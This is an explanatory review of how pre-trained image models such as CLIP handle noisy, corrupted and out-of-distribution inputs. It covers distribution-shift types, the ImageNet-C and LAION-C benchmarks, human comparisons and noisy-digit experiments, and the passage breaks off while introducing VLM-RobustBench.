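# How pre-trained models respond to noisy, corrupted and unfamiliar inputs

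## What noise, outliers and distribution shift mean for a pre-trained model

A pre-trained model is a neural network trained on a large general dataset before it is used for a particular task. Developers of image classifiers, speech recognisers and chatbots commonly start from one so that they don't have to collect a huge dataset of their own. The finished system often receives inputs that differ from the training data, such as blurred photographs, mistyped text or images from a hospital's new scanner. Robustness is the extent to which a model keeps working despite such differences. Researchers study how far performance falls, why it falls, and what can reduce the loss.

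Developers might train a program to name the object in a picture using images from the web, and a shop might then run it on photographs from a cheap camera above the counter. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, tested a similar case. In a dark room, they showed 2,000 pictures on a large screen and photographed each one many times, with the lamps on or off and with different sensor sensitivities, shutter speeds and apertures. ResNet-50, an older standard image network, correctly named 86.3% of the original pictures and 32.2% of the photographs taken on automatic exposure. Im, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement Plasticity*, ran the pre-trained model CLIP on the same collection, and its accuracy fell from 87.6% to 49.0%. On a second collection of the same kind, its accuracy was 37.7%.

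Most of the loss came from the exposure, not from the artificial step of photographing a screen. When software picked, from 27 shots of each picture at different settings, the one that gave the most confident prediction, CLIP was right 82.5% of the time on the first collection.

### From pre-training to a working classifier

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images from the internet, each with its accompanying text. Nobody has to sort the images into categories for this kind of training. CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers), and the other turns a piece of text into a vector of the same length. A batch of N image-text pairs allows N² combinations, of which N are real. Training adjusts both networks so that the vectors of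 the N real pairs point in similar directions and those of the N² − N false pairs do not.

The shop can turn CLIP into a classifier in several ways. In zero-shot use, a developer types the name of each class, such as "kettle" or "toaster", and the program picks the class whose text vector is closest to the photograph's vector. For a linear probe, the developer keeps CLIP's weights fixed and uses labelled pictures to train a single linear layer on its output vectors. Fine-tuning also uses labelled pictures, but it updates CLIP's own weights, usually throughout the network. Training on labelled pictures improves accuracy on similar data. CLIP scored 76.2% on the ImageNet test zero-shot and 85.4% with a linear layer fitted to ImageNet's training pictures. Full fine-tuning typically does better still on such data, according to *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang,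 Vendrow and Mądry, 2024). CLIP's two-network design is still in use. *Clipstral* (Csákány, 2026) compares a new model of this type with 13 others whose weights are public.

ImageNet is a collection of photographs that people labelled by hand. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) counted 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories, but researchers usually use the name for a subset with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images, which was used in a yearly competition. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winning error rate, with five guesses allowed per picture, fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, when the organisers ended the classification contest.

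LAION is a non-profit organisation that publishes open datasets of image-text pairs, which researchers need because OpenAI never released CLIP's training data. To build *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) took images and their captions from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and kept the 5.85 billion pairs whose image and text an existing CLIP model scored as similar. LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023 after an outside researcher found that it contained links to suspected child sexual abuse material. LAION (2024) then released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with 5.5 billion links to images.

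### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

Let X stand for an input, here a photograph, and Y for its right label. The input distribution P(X) describes how often each kind of photograph turns up. The labelling rule P(Y|X) gives the probability of each label for a given photograph. Multiplied together they give the joint distribution of photographs and labels, which also splits the other way round:

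P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y)

P(Y) is how common each label is, and P(X|Y) is how the members of a class look. A distribution shift is any difference in P(X, Y) between the training data and the data in use. Researchers sort shifts by the factor that changes, and *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the usual definitions:

- Covariate shift changes P(X) and leaves P(Y|X) alone. The new camera makes every picture darker, and a kettle is still a kettle.
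- Label shift, or prior probability shift, changes P(Y) and leaves P(X|Y) alone. In December the shop photographs far more toys, each of which looks as it did in July.
- Concept shift changes P(Y|X) while P(X) stays put. The same round ball is a football in London and a soccer ball in Chicago.

Label shift, a change in how common each class is, can change the best answer for an input even when each class looks the same as before. Suppose a toaster is three times as likely as a kettle to produce a particular blurred picture. If a shop handles equal numbers of both, the probability that the picture shows a toaster is 75%. If only one in ten items is a toaster and the rest are kettles, the probability is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.9), or 25%, and the best answer becomes kettle.

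There is no general defence against concept shift, a change in the relation between inputs and labels. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) ranks it as the hardest case for any learning method, since no method can withstand arbitrary changes of this kind. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives the extreme example of a two-class task in which the labels are swapped. A previously perfect model would then get every input wrong, and only new labels could repair it.

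Most work on robustness therefore concerns covariate shift, but even there the definition has limits. Some of the photographs that Baek and colleagues took had lost the visual features that identify the object, and no classifier, however robust, can recover the label from such a photograph. So a fall in accuracy can reflect both a weakness of the model and information that the sensor never captured.

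In practice, the types of distribution shift tend to occur together. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mention a model that identifies tumours in tissue slides from one hospital and may do badly at another. The second hospital's equipment may make the slides look different, which is covariate shift. The hospital may also see more advanced cases, and its pathologists may use a different threshold for calling a tumour malignant.

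### Noise, corruption, outliers and new sources

Random noise alters each pixel more or less independently. Camera sensors produce it from the uneven arrival of light particles and from their own amplifiers, above all in dim light, as Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions*, explain. A structured corruption changes many pixels together according to some rule. Examples are the smear from a moving object, a lens out of focus, rain, and the blocky traces of image compression. The difference has practical consequences. Averaging ten noisy shots of a kettle gives a cleaner picture, while averaging ten out-of-focus shots gives one that is still out of focus. In both cases the right label stays the same. (Wrong labels in the training data also go by the name of noise, but they are a separate problem: they spoil what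 the model learns rather than the input it receives.)

An outlier is a single case far from the rest, such as one of a shop's photographs with a thumb over the lens. It can also be a single value within an input, like a dead pixel or a patient's age entered as 999. An outlier among the shop's photographs is little help in predicting what the next one will look like. A change of source, such as a new camera, affects every picture that follows. The new pictures all differ from the old ones, perhaps only by a slight yellow tint, and none may look odd on its own. The shop can't set them aside as it would an outlier, because it would have to discard everything the new camera takes.

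An attacker searches for a change, often too small for a person to notice, that makes a particular model give a wrong answer, so studies of attacks examine the worst input someone could construct. Noise, blur, stray outliers and new cameras occur regardless of which model is used, and studies of them measure how well a model performs in ordinary bad conditions.

### Out-of-distribution relative to what?

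An input is out-of-distribution if it does not come from the same source as the training data. The term is meaningful only relative to a particular training set, which is hard to specify for web-trained models.

A test made of sketches is a fair test of how a model trained on ImageNet handles unfamiliar images, but it may not be for a model trained on LAION, which contains far more sketches and other non-photographic images. This problem is called domain contamination. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) measured the difference by training a classifier to tell natural photographs from renditions, such as sketches and paintings. By a strict count, renditions made up at least 0.4% of ImageNet's 1,281,167 training images, or roughly 5,000 images. They made up at least 7.9%, or about 16 million, of the roughly 200 million LAION images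 that remained after near-duplicates were removed.

Outsiders don't have access to CLIP's training data, so Im and colleagues had to use ImageNet as a stand-in when they needed statistics on its training images. Radford and colleagues, who had the data, searched it for near-duplicates of test images from 35 datasets. The median overlap was 2.2%, and it rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. This suggests that copied test images had little effect on CLIP's scores, but it doesn't show how familiar the test images were, because a training set can contain thousands of sketches of kettles without containing the one in the test.

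Even a web-sized dataset doesn't contain everything. Radford and colleagues found almost no images in CLIP's training data that resembled MNIST, a classic set of handwritten digits. Zero-shot CLIP read only 88% of those digits correctly, fewer than a simple statistical classifier working on the raw pixels. Images also vary across the web. Hochlehnert, Nezhurina and colleagues report in *LAION Big Video Dataset* that frames from online videos have a different visual distribution from the usual web image collections.

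Modern models go through several rounds of training on different data, so an input can be in-distribution for pre-training and out-of-distribution for fine-tuning. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes naming the training stage. Suppose the shop fine-tunes CLIP on tidy catalogue pictures. Dim, grainy photographs are absent from the catalogue but probably occur somewhere among the 400 million web images used for pre-training. For such a model, it is usually better to ask how common this kind of input was at each stage than whether it was in or out of distribution.

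### What can fail

Corrupted or unfamiliar inputs can lower a model's accuracy, the share of its answers that are right, and can separately harm its calibration. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. CLIP was right on 49% of the auto-exposed photographs. If its confidence had dropped to match, the shop would at least know to check the answers, but if it had stayed near 90%, about half the labels would be wrong with no warning. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, describes very confident false predictions on shifted data as common in deep learning.

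The remaining failure is in flagging unfamiliar inputs. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes out-of-distribution detection as a way to pick out unfamiliar cases for further scrutiny. But an input can be unfamiliar because the object belongs to none of the classes or because a known object is badly photographed. Baek and colleagues tried five detection methods on both kinds of input. ViM was the best at catching objects from unknown classes, but it accepted many badly exposed pictures that the classifier had misclassified. They favour a criterion that depends on the model, under which a detector should accept the inputs the model classifies correctly and reject the others, so a dim photograph that CLIP classifies correctly would not need a flag.

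### What each kind of study can answer

Researchers distinguish synthetic shifts, which they make by digitally altering existing test data, from natural ones, which come from real variation in lighting, place or method of collection. Studies also differ in which factors they hold fixed. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) listed five possible causes of CLIP's robustness, among them the size of its training set, the variety of its images and its use of language. CLIP differed from older models in all five respects, so separating the causes required new training runs.

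| Kind of study | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that corrupt existing inputs at set strengths | How much does this disturbance cost, with everything else the same? | Whether real disturbances cost as much |
| Checks of confidence and detection | Does confidence fall when accuracy does, and do warnings catch the errors? | How to restore the lost accuracy |
| Comparisons of many models on newly collected data | Does a model do better than its ordinary accuracy predicts (effective robustness)? | Which feature of the model is responsible |
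| Training experiments that vary one ingredient | What causes the robustness? | Whether the answer holds for much larger models |
| Mathematical models | When can pre-training help, for instance if a shift adds new kinds of input rather than changing how often familiar ones occur? | Whether real networks meet the assumptions |
| Experiments with fine-tuning, altered training data or adaptation during use | What does a remedy gain, and what does it cost? | Whether the gain carries over to other disturbances |
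| Studies at hospitals and other sites of use | How did this system do here? | Which of several simultaneous changes was to blame |

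## Tests that corrupt images: how they are scored and what they show

In a corruption test, software damages copies of labelled pictures by a set amount, so any extra errors the model makes come from the damage. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) set the pattern for such tests with ImageNet-C. This benchmark consists of damaged copies of ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures, which researchers keep out of training.

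### How ImageNet-C works

The test uses 15 corruptions in four groups:

- Noise: Gaussian noise, as in dim light; shot noise, from the uneven arrival of light; and impulse noise, which scatters wrongly coloured pixels.
- Blur: a lens out of focus, frosted glass, a moving camera, and a camera rushing towards the object.
- Weather: snow, frost on the lens, fog, and changes in brightness.
- Digital: changes in contrast, pixelation, JPEG compression, and elastic distortion, which stretches or squeezes small regions.

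Each of the 15 corruptions comes in five severities, from barely visible to almost unrecognisable, so every picture yields 75 damaged copies and the test has 3.75 million images. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on these corruptions, because a model trained on them will look more robust than it is. They supplied four extra corruptions for tuning, such as spatter on the lens.

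Some corruptions are harder than others. Fog often hides an object, while a change in brightness seldom does. To put them on a common scale, Hendrycks and Dietterich divided a model's errors by those of AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012. Let E(s, c) be the model's error rate on corruption c at severity s, and A(s, c) AlexNet's. The corruption error is

CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [A(1, c) + … + A(5, c)]

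and the mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of CE(c) over the 15 corruptions. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better.

A model can get a good mCE simply by being accurate on everything. The relative version therefore subtracts each network's error rate on clean pictures, E₀ or A₀, before dividing:

Relative CE(c) = [(E(1, c) − E₀) + … + (E(5, c) − E₀)] / [(A(1, c) − A₀) + … + (A(5, c) − A₀)]

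In an example with invented error rates, AlexNet gets 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90% of foggy pictures wrong at the five severities, and a newer model gets 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70% wrong. The sums are 350 and 250, so the newer model's corruption error is 250/350, or 71%. On clean pictures, AlexNet gets 40% wrong and the newer model 20%. Subtracting each model's clean error rate once for each severity leaves 150 for both, so the newer model's relative corruption error is 100%. Fog adds the same number of percentage points to both models' error rates, so the newer model's lead in fog comes entirely from its lower error rate on clean pictures.

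ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7%, well below AlexNet's 100%, but its relative mCE was 105.0%, slightly above AlexNet's 100%. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet-50. Some later designs did better on both measures. ResNeXt-101, a much larger network, had an mCE of 62.2% and a relative mCE of 80.1%.

However, the relative score favors weak models. AlexNet misclassified 43.5% of clean pictures, so its accuracy could fall by at most 56.5 percentage points, whereas ResNet-50's could fall by 76.1. It makes sense to read both scores together.

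### What the mean leaves out

Multigrid and MSDNet, two networks that analyse a picture at several scales at once, both misclassified 24.6% of clean pictures and had almost equal mCEs, at 73.3% and 73.6%. But Multigrid did noticeably better on noise, so MSDNet must have made up most of the difference on other corruptions. A shop whose cheap camera takes noisy pictures in dim light would have good reason to choose Multigrid, but it couldn't tell that from the mCEs.

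Dividing by AlexNet's errors also hides how often a model is wrong. Suppose, again with invented figures, that AlexNet gets 90% of pictures wrong behind frosted glass and 50% wrong in strong light, while another model gets 81% and 45% wrong. The second model's corruption error is 90% in both cases, although it is wrong nearly twice as often behind the glass as in strong light.

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, object to using a reference network because the resulting scale depends on that network's quirks. They instead grade each distortion by how much it lowers human accuracy, measured against the normal variation between people on undistorted pictures. People did not score significantly above chance on 11 of the 65 combinations of distortion and strength in the older dataset they analysed. They recommend leaving out pictures that people cannot recognise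 at all when the aim is to compare models with people.

A benchmark's scores also depend on which corruptions it includes. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) describes two corruptions as overlapping when networks that resist one also tend to resist the other. Three of ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions are kinds of noise, so a method that helps against noise in general may have that improvement counted three times.

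One unusual corruption can decide which model ranks higher. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) reports tests of video encoders, networks that turn a clip into vectors, on six corruptions. V-JEPA 2.1 kept 87.2% of its clean accuracy on average, and the much older V-JEPA 1 kept 87.4%. Without elastic distortion, the averages were 97.2% for V-JEPA 2.1 and 93.1% for V-JEPA 1, which puts the newer model clearly ahead. These averages imply that V-JEPA 2.1 kept only about 37% of its clean accuracy under elastic distortion.

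### Why ImageNet-C means less for web-trained models

The networks in the original ImageNet-C comparison had trained only on ImageNet's mostly clean photographs, so heavy blur or noise was largely new to them. Web collections are less clean. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION's image collection for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms, and easily found similar pictures. ImageNet-C therefore suffers from domain contamination, as sketch tests do, meaning that a web-trained model may do well because its training data included similar corruptions.

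Models trained on generated pictures offer some support for this explanation. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024) compares them with networks trained on real photographs. CLIP, which was trained on real photographs, fell from 68.3% accuracy on clean pictures to 44.1% under shot noise, keeping about 65% of its accuracy. Its counterpart trained on generated pictures fell from 55.1% to 19.9%, keeping 36%. The paper attributes the difference to corruptions already present in real photographs. That is plausible, but generated pictures also differ from photographs in other ways.

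Models are not always robust to familiar corruptions, either. Schiappa, Azad and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness Analysis on Foundational Segmentation Models*, tested seven model designs that mark which pixels belong to which object. Of 17 corruptions, blur and compression caused the most trouble, although both are common on the web. In one picture, ODISE, a system built partly on CLIP, labelled a person as a handbag at the mildest level of JPEG compression. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a possible mechanism from work by Bao and colleagues: as corruption increases, CLIP's vectors for different pictures move closer together, which makes different objects harder to tell apart.

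Li and colleagues also argue that ImageNet-C scores have levelled off, which they show most clearly on a simplified version with 16 classes. On the full 1,000 classes, current models still get clearly different scores. *DINOv3* (2025), which introduces an image encoder from Meta, reports linear-probe results for nine encoders. Their accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures ranged only from 84.8% to 89.3%, but their ImageNet-C scores, where lower is better, ranged from 40.0 to 19.6. SigLIP 2 and PEcore were almost level on clean pictures, at 89.1% and 89.3%, but scored 30.0 and 22.7 on corrupted ones. So a bigger problem with ImageNet-C than levelling off is that nobody can tell how much of a good score comes from familiarity.

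### LAION-C: distortions meant to be new

Researchers had already extended ImageNet-C in several directions. The survey by Wang and colleagues lists one successor with ten corruptions chosen to look unlike the originals, and another that uses the depth of the scene to make its fog and blur more realistic. Li and colleagues went for distortions so artificial that they should be rare even among billions of web images:

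- Mosaic replaces each small tile of the picture with another photograph of similar average colour.
- Glitched shifts rectangular regions sideways and pulls the colour channels apart.
- Vertical Lines redraws the picture as short coloured strokes.
- Geometric Shapes covers it with 150 to 1,000 overlapping squares, circles and stars.
- Stickers pastes on 100 to 1,200 small patches cut from other photographs.
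- Luminance Checkerboard changes the brightness of the cells of a 14-by-14 grid in a checkerboard pattern.

Each distortion has five intensities. At the highest, the shapes hide about 93% of the object and the stickers about 92%. Li and colleagues applied the distortions to 273 photographs from each of 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and fruit, which made 131,040 test images. They tested 58 image models, ranging from older networks trained only on ImageNet to large models trained on web data. They also gave 48,000 of the images to the general-purpose models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both since superseded.

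They offer three kinds of evidence that LAION-C is less familiar than ImageNet-C. One is the search that turned up ImageNet-C's corruptions in LAION. Another is difficulty: on the 16-class version of ImageNet-C the models' scores reached a plateau, while on LAION-C they were lower and much more spread out. The last is a measure called the Fréchet distance. For two collections of images, it compares the means μ of their CLIP vectors and the covariance matrices Σ, which describe how the vectors spread:

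d = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C.

For the human comparison, 19 students each gave 600 answers in a dark booth, 11,400 in total. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The warm-up used other distortions, so nobody had practised on the ones in the test. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five intensities. "Best model" is the highest score for that distortion among the 18 models that Li and colleagues list individually. The last two columns come from a separate experiment on ViT-H, a large CLIP-type model.

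| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best model | ViT-H as released | ViT-H trained on the distortions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Vertical Lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Geometric Shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 | 24.6 | 67.4 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 98.6 | 88.2 | 97.8 |

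The best models roughly matched the best people on Mosaic, Glitched and Vertical Lines, and beat them easily on the other three distortions. At the highest intensity of Vertical Lines, though, people did better than every model. The best model overall, EVA-G, averaged 67.5%, against 54.1% for GPT-4o and 50.2% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The best human score, 55.2%, combines the results of the best person on each distortion, because each student worked on only two.

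Some of the models' lead may come from the background. When stickers hide nearly the whole object, a strip of water at the edge of the picture still makes "boat" a good guess. Li and colleagues suspect that certain models use such clues, which would raise their scores on the test but work poorly for recognising a boat on a trailer.

Low scores might also mean that the distortions had destroyed the information needed to answer. To test this, Li and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-H on more than 336,000 other ImageNet pictures with the same distortions. Accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on Mosaic and from 24.6% to 67.4% on Stickers, and hardly changed on clean pictures. The distorted pictures therefore retain enough information for a model trained on these distortions to classify most of them correctly. The exact gain on Stickers is uncertain, because the paper's own breakdown by intensity averages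 to a smaller one, from about 45% to 61%. Li and colleagues think the trained model probably relies on features people would not use, so the experiment does not show that a model could solve the test by recognising objects as people do.

### Do models and people make the same mistakes?

Two observers can be equally accurate and still fail on different pictures. Error consistency, written κ, measures how far their failures coincide:

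κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of pictures on which both are right or both are wrong, and p_e is the share expected by chance. For accuracies a and b, p_e = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). Suppose a model is right on 80% of pictures and a person on 60%. They would agree by chance on 0.48 + 0.08 = 56% of them. If they actually agree on 70%, κ is 0.14/0.44, or 0.32. A κ of 1 means that they fail on exactly the same pictures, and 0 means that they agree no more often than expected by chance.

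On LAION-C, κ between models and people ranged from about 0 to 0.45. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the models match human accuracy in a different way than people do. But they collected only one human answer per image, so they could not measure how well people agree with each other on these distortions. Two people might agree only moderately.

*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) points out that a gap in accuracy also limits κ. A model that is much more accurate than people must often disagree with them, whatever method it uses. In the invented example, even if the person missed every picture the model missed, the two would agree on 80% of pictures and κ would be only 0.55. On LAION-C's Geometric Shapes, where EVA-G scores 81.0% and the average person 34.3%, κ cannot exceed about 0.22.

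Results on the older distortions that Xu and colleagues analysed, where several people had classified the images, are better evidence of a real difference. People's errors overlapped more with other people's than with almost any model's. CLIP and similar models were the most consistently human-like models under both mild and strong distortion.

Part of the difference comes from fine detail. When Wolff and colleagues blurred the test images for a large CLIP-type model, its κ with people rose from 0.28 to 0.37. The people saw each image for only a fifth of a second, too briefly to take in much detail, and the blur removed similar detail from the model's input. A model can therefore make more human-like errors because it has less information, which is little help to a user who only needs the right label.

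### Harder is not the same as less familiar

The case for LAION-C depends on its distortions being new to web-trained models, and the evidence for that is weaker than it looks. Li and colleagues treat low accuracy as a sign of unfamiliarity, but they had adjusted the intensities until either people or a standard vision model did no better than guessing at the top level, so the test was bound to be hard. For example, a boat with nine tenths of it covered by stickers would be hard to recognize even for a model that had seen millions of similar images.

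The Fréchet distance has a similar weakness, because a strong distortion can move CLIP's vectors a long way even if the distortion is not new. The search of LAION is good evidence that the web contains blurred and compressed images, but it is little evidence of how rare the new distortions are. Photo mosaics and glitch art, for example, are established genres online.

Web-trained models keep much of their advantage on LAION-C, which is rough evidence that they did well on ImageNet-C for reasons beyond having seen its corruptions in training. A large model built on OpenAI's CLIP scored 57.8% on LAION-C, while a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 19.9%. These two models also differ in size and design, so the gap can't be attributed to web data alone. A mid-sized model trained on the full ImageNet collection even outscored a mid-sized model trained on two billion LAION images, 47.1% to 36.4%,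 though the LAION model also divided its images into coarser patches.

ImageNet-C and LAION-C also rank models similarly. Across 40 models, Li and colleagues found a Kendall rank correlation of 0.66, which means the two tests put about 83% of model pairs in the same order. LAION-C is a useful second test mainly because it spreads the scores of strong models further apart. A cleaner test of familiarity would match the two sets of distortions for difficulty, perhaps on the human scale of Xu and colleagues, and compare models whose training images are known.

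### Do artificial distortions predict real failures?

Cameras don't produce mosaics of other photographs, so the practical value of LAION-C depends on whether models that cope with one strange distortion also tend to cope with others. For ordinary corruptions, there is some direct evidence from *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025), which studied models trained to label every part of a street scene. Their scores on ImageNet-C's corruptions at middle severity correlated very strongly with their scores on real driving pictures taken in adverse conditions. A developer could therefore use the synthetic test to choose between such models, but could not tell from the correlation how much accuracy the chosen model will lose in real fog. The correlation also doesn't cover mosaics or stickers.

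Corruptions can also be chosen to suit the job. Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, described six fields of use to GPT-4o, which picked suitable corruptions from a list, such as clouds for satellite pictures. CLIP was the most robust of three models overall, but SigLIP did better in some fields, which a single ranking on a general test would not have shown.

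Corruption tests can also work without labels, by counting how often a model changes its answer when software corrupts the picture. Hendrycks and Dietterich used the same idea on short sequences of nearly identical images. When an object changed slightly in size from one frame to the next, a ResNet-18 switched its answer 15.6% of the time. A shop could run this check on its own unlabelled photographs. It would still need some labels to detect consistent errors, because a model that mistakes every kettle for a toaster, in both clean and blurred pictures, never changes its answer.

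## How accuracy falls as a disturbance grows

ImageNet-C's score adds up a model's errors at five severities, so two models with the same total can behave very differently. Suppose one model gets 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60% of pictures wrong as blur increases, and another gets 10, 10, 10, 80 and 90% wrong. Both totals are 200, but the second model is better on slightly blurred pictures and worse on badly blurred ones. A developer who tested only the three mildest levels would pick the second model without knowing that its error rate jumps to 80% at the fourth.

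### Noisy digits

In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) looked for collapses of this kind in real networks. (They are a different team from the Li and colleagues who made LAION-C.) They added Gaussian noise to the handwritten digits of MNIST, raising its standard deviation in ten steps of 0.08, up to 0.8, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

The networks trained only on clean digits and digits at step 1, so every later step was new to them. They started from random weights, without any pre-training. The smallest had four layers and about 370,000 parameters, while ResNet-50 had about 25 million. The team tried ordinary training, which minimises the average error on the training pictures, and more than 20 algorithms designed to help a network cope with new sources of data. Mixup, for example, trains a network on blends of two pictures. CAD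 is meant to remove any trace of a picture's source from the network's features.

For each algorithm, the team trained 20 versions with different starting weights and settings, then picked the three that did best at step 4, as a developer with some moderately noisy test data might. The table shows the average accuracy of those three, in per cent, on MNIST with Gaussian noise.

| Training method | Small network, step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 | ResNet-50, step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
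|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.8 | 47.7 | 26.5 | 97.4 | 84.0 | 54.8 |
| Mixup | 93.2 | 84.1 | 69.2 | 85.4 | 49.2 | 26.6 |
| CAD | 94.1 | 78.7 | 58.6 | 78.8 | 50.6 | 30.5 |
| VREx | 90.1 | 74.3 | 53.4 | 64.6 | 32.1 | 17.4 |
| Spectral decoupling | 81.7 | 57.7 | 35.7 | 97.8 | 92.4 | 76.5 |

With ordinary training, ResNet-50 misread fewer than 3 digits in 100 at step 4. A developer who stopped testing there would have thought the noise problem nearly solved. At step 6, where the noise was 50% stronger, the same networks misread 45 in 100. The small network's accuracy fell to 26.5%, when guessing would give about 10%. The exact size of these falls is uncertain, since the three ResNet-50 networks differed widely at step 6 (54.8 ± 14.6% accuracy), but every method in the table lost accuracy quickly.

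The ranking of the methods also changed. On the small network, CAD was slightly ahead of Mixup at step 4 but more than 10 percentage points behind at step 6. Mixup did much better than ordinary training on the small network but much worse on ResNet-50. So results at one noise level and network size are a poor guide to which method to use at another.

Li and colleagues suggest that the collapse comes from the features the networks rely on. They drew heat maps showing which parts of a picture most influenced the answer. A network with ordinary training depended on small local details, while one trained with CAD depended more on the digit's overall shape. Local details work well until noise obscures them, which would explain why accuracy holds up for several steps and then drops. The maps cover only two networks and a few example digits, so they illustrate this explanation but don't prove it.

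The pattern seen with digits also appeared with photographs. The team darkened CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and added shot noise to imitate a camera in poor light. The networks that did best in mild conditions were often well behind others in severe ones. Training on more of the mild noise levels narrowed the differences, but slowly.

### Training on the worst case

Li and colleagues tested whether training a network on the worst conditions it will meet also prepares it for milder ones. They trained networks on clean pictures plus pictures disturbed at a single, stronger level.

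Networks trained on digits with strong Gaussian noise also did better on mild noise than networks trained only on clean digits. But networks trained on both upright and steeply rotated digits sometimes did worse on slight rotations than networks trained only on upright ones. Part of the reason may be that the researchers split 60,000 pictures between the two orientations, so the networks trained on both saw half as many upright digits. Training on digits turned by 80 degrees also helps little with digits turned by 10, because a network can learn the two orientations separately without learning to recognize the angles in between.

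On low-light photographs, training on clean pictures and step 5 protected networks at the milder steps, but training on clean pictures and step 10 made them clearly worse there and even lowered their accuracy on clean pictures. A smaller experiment with impulse noise on digits followed the same pattern. Gaussian noise gave a different result on the same digits, so it would be hard to guess in advance which disturbances allow this shortcut, and training on several levels is safer.

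### Does pre-training flatten the curve?

The team tested whether CLIP's training on web images makes its features less sensitive to noise. They compared three sets of starting weights for both ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 (a network that processes an image as a grid of patches): CLIP's weights, weights trained on ImageNet, and random weights. They fitted a linear probe to each pre-trained network and trained the randomly initialized ones in full.

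ResNet-50 did about equally well on clean MNIST digits whether it started from CLIP's weights, ImageNet weights or random ones. But at the lowest level of Gaussian noise, the network with CLIP's weights fell more than 40 percentage points behind the one trained from scratch, and the gap grew until the noise was moderate. The network with ImageNet weights also lost much more accuracy than the one trained from scratch. ViT-B/32 showed a similar but slightly milder pattern. Under rotation, the pre-trained networks were only slightly worse than those trained from scratch at small and moderate angles, and much better at large ones.

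Li and colleagues attribute the difference to familiarity, because Gaussian noise is rare in the pre-training images and rotated objects are more common. The results fit this explanation, but they also fit two others. First, Radford and colleagues found that handwritten digits were also rare in CLIP's training data, so noisy digits may have been unfamiliar in two ways. Second, the networks trained from scratch could adjust every layer to the digits, while the pre-trained networks could adjust only the last. The result is therefore a reason for caution about linear probes fitted to clean data, but weaker evidence about pre-training in general. Adding step 1 noise to the probe's training data made the ImageNet network considerably more robust, so its features contained information that the first probe had not used.

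The team also tested the networks on ImageNet photographs of 15 bird species, with added noise or reduced resolution. The ImageNet weights held up better than CLIP's, and their lead grew as the pictures got worse. The comparison favoured the ImageNet networks, though, because they had already learned from labelled pictures in the same collection to tell those 15 species apart.

### When mild distortions cost more than strong ones

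The noisy digits at least became harder in a predictable order. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested in *VLM-RobustBench* whether the same is true of vision-language models, which take a picture and a written question and reply in text. They gave 11 open-weight models from four families multiple-choice questions and distorted only the pictures. They applied 42 distortions at low, middle and high severity, and another seven that were either on or off, such as turning the picture upside down, for a total of 133 settings.

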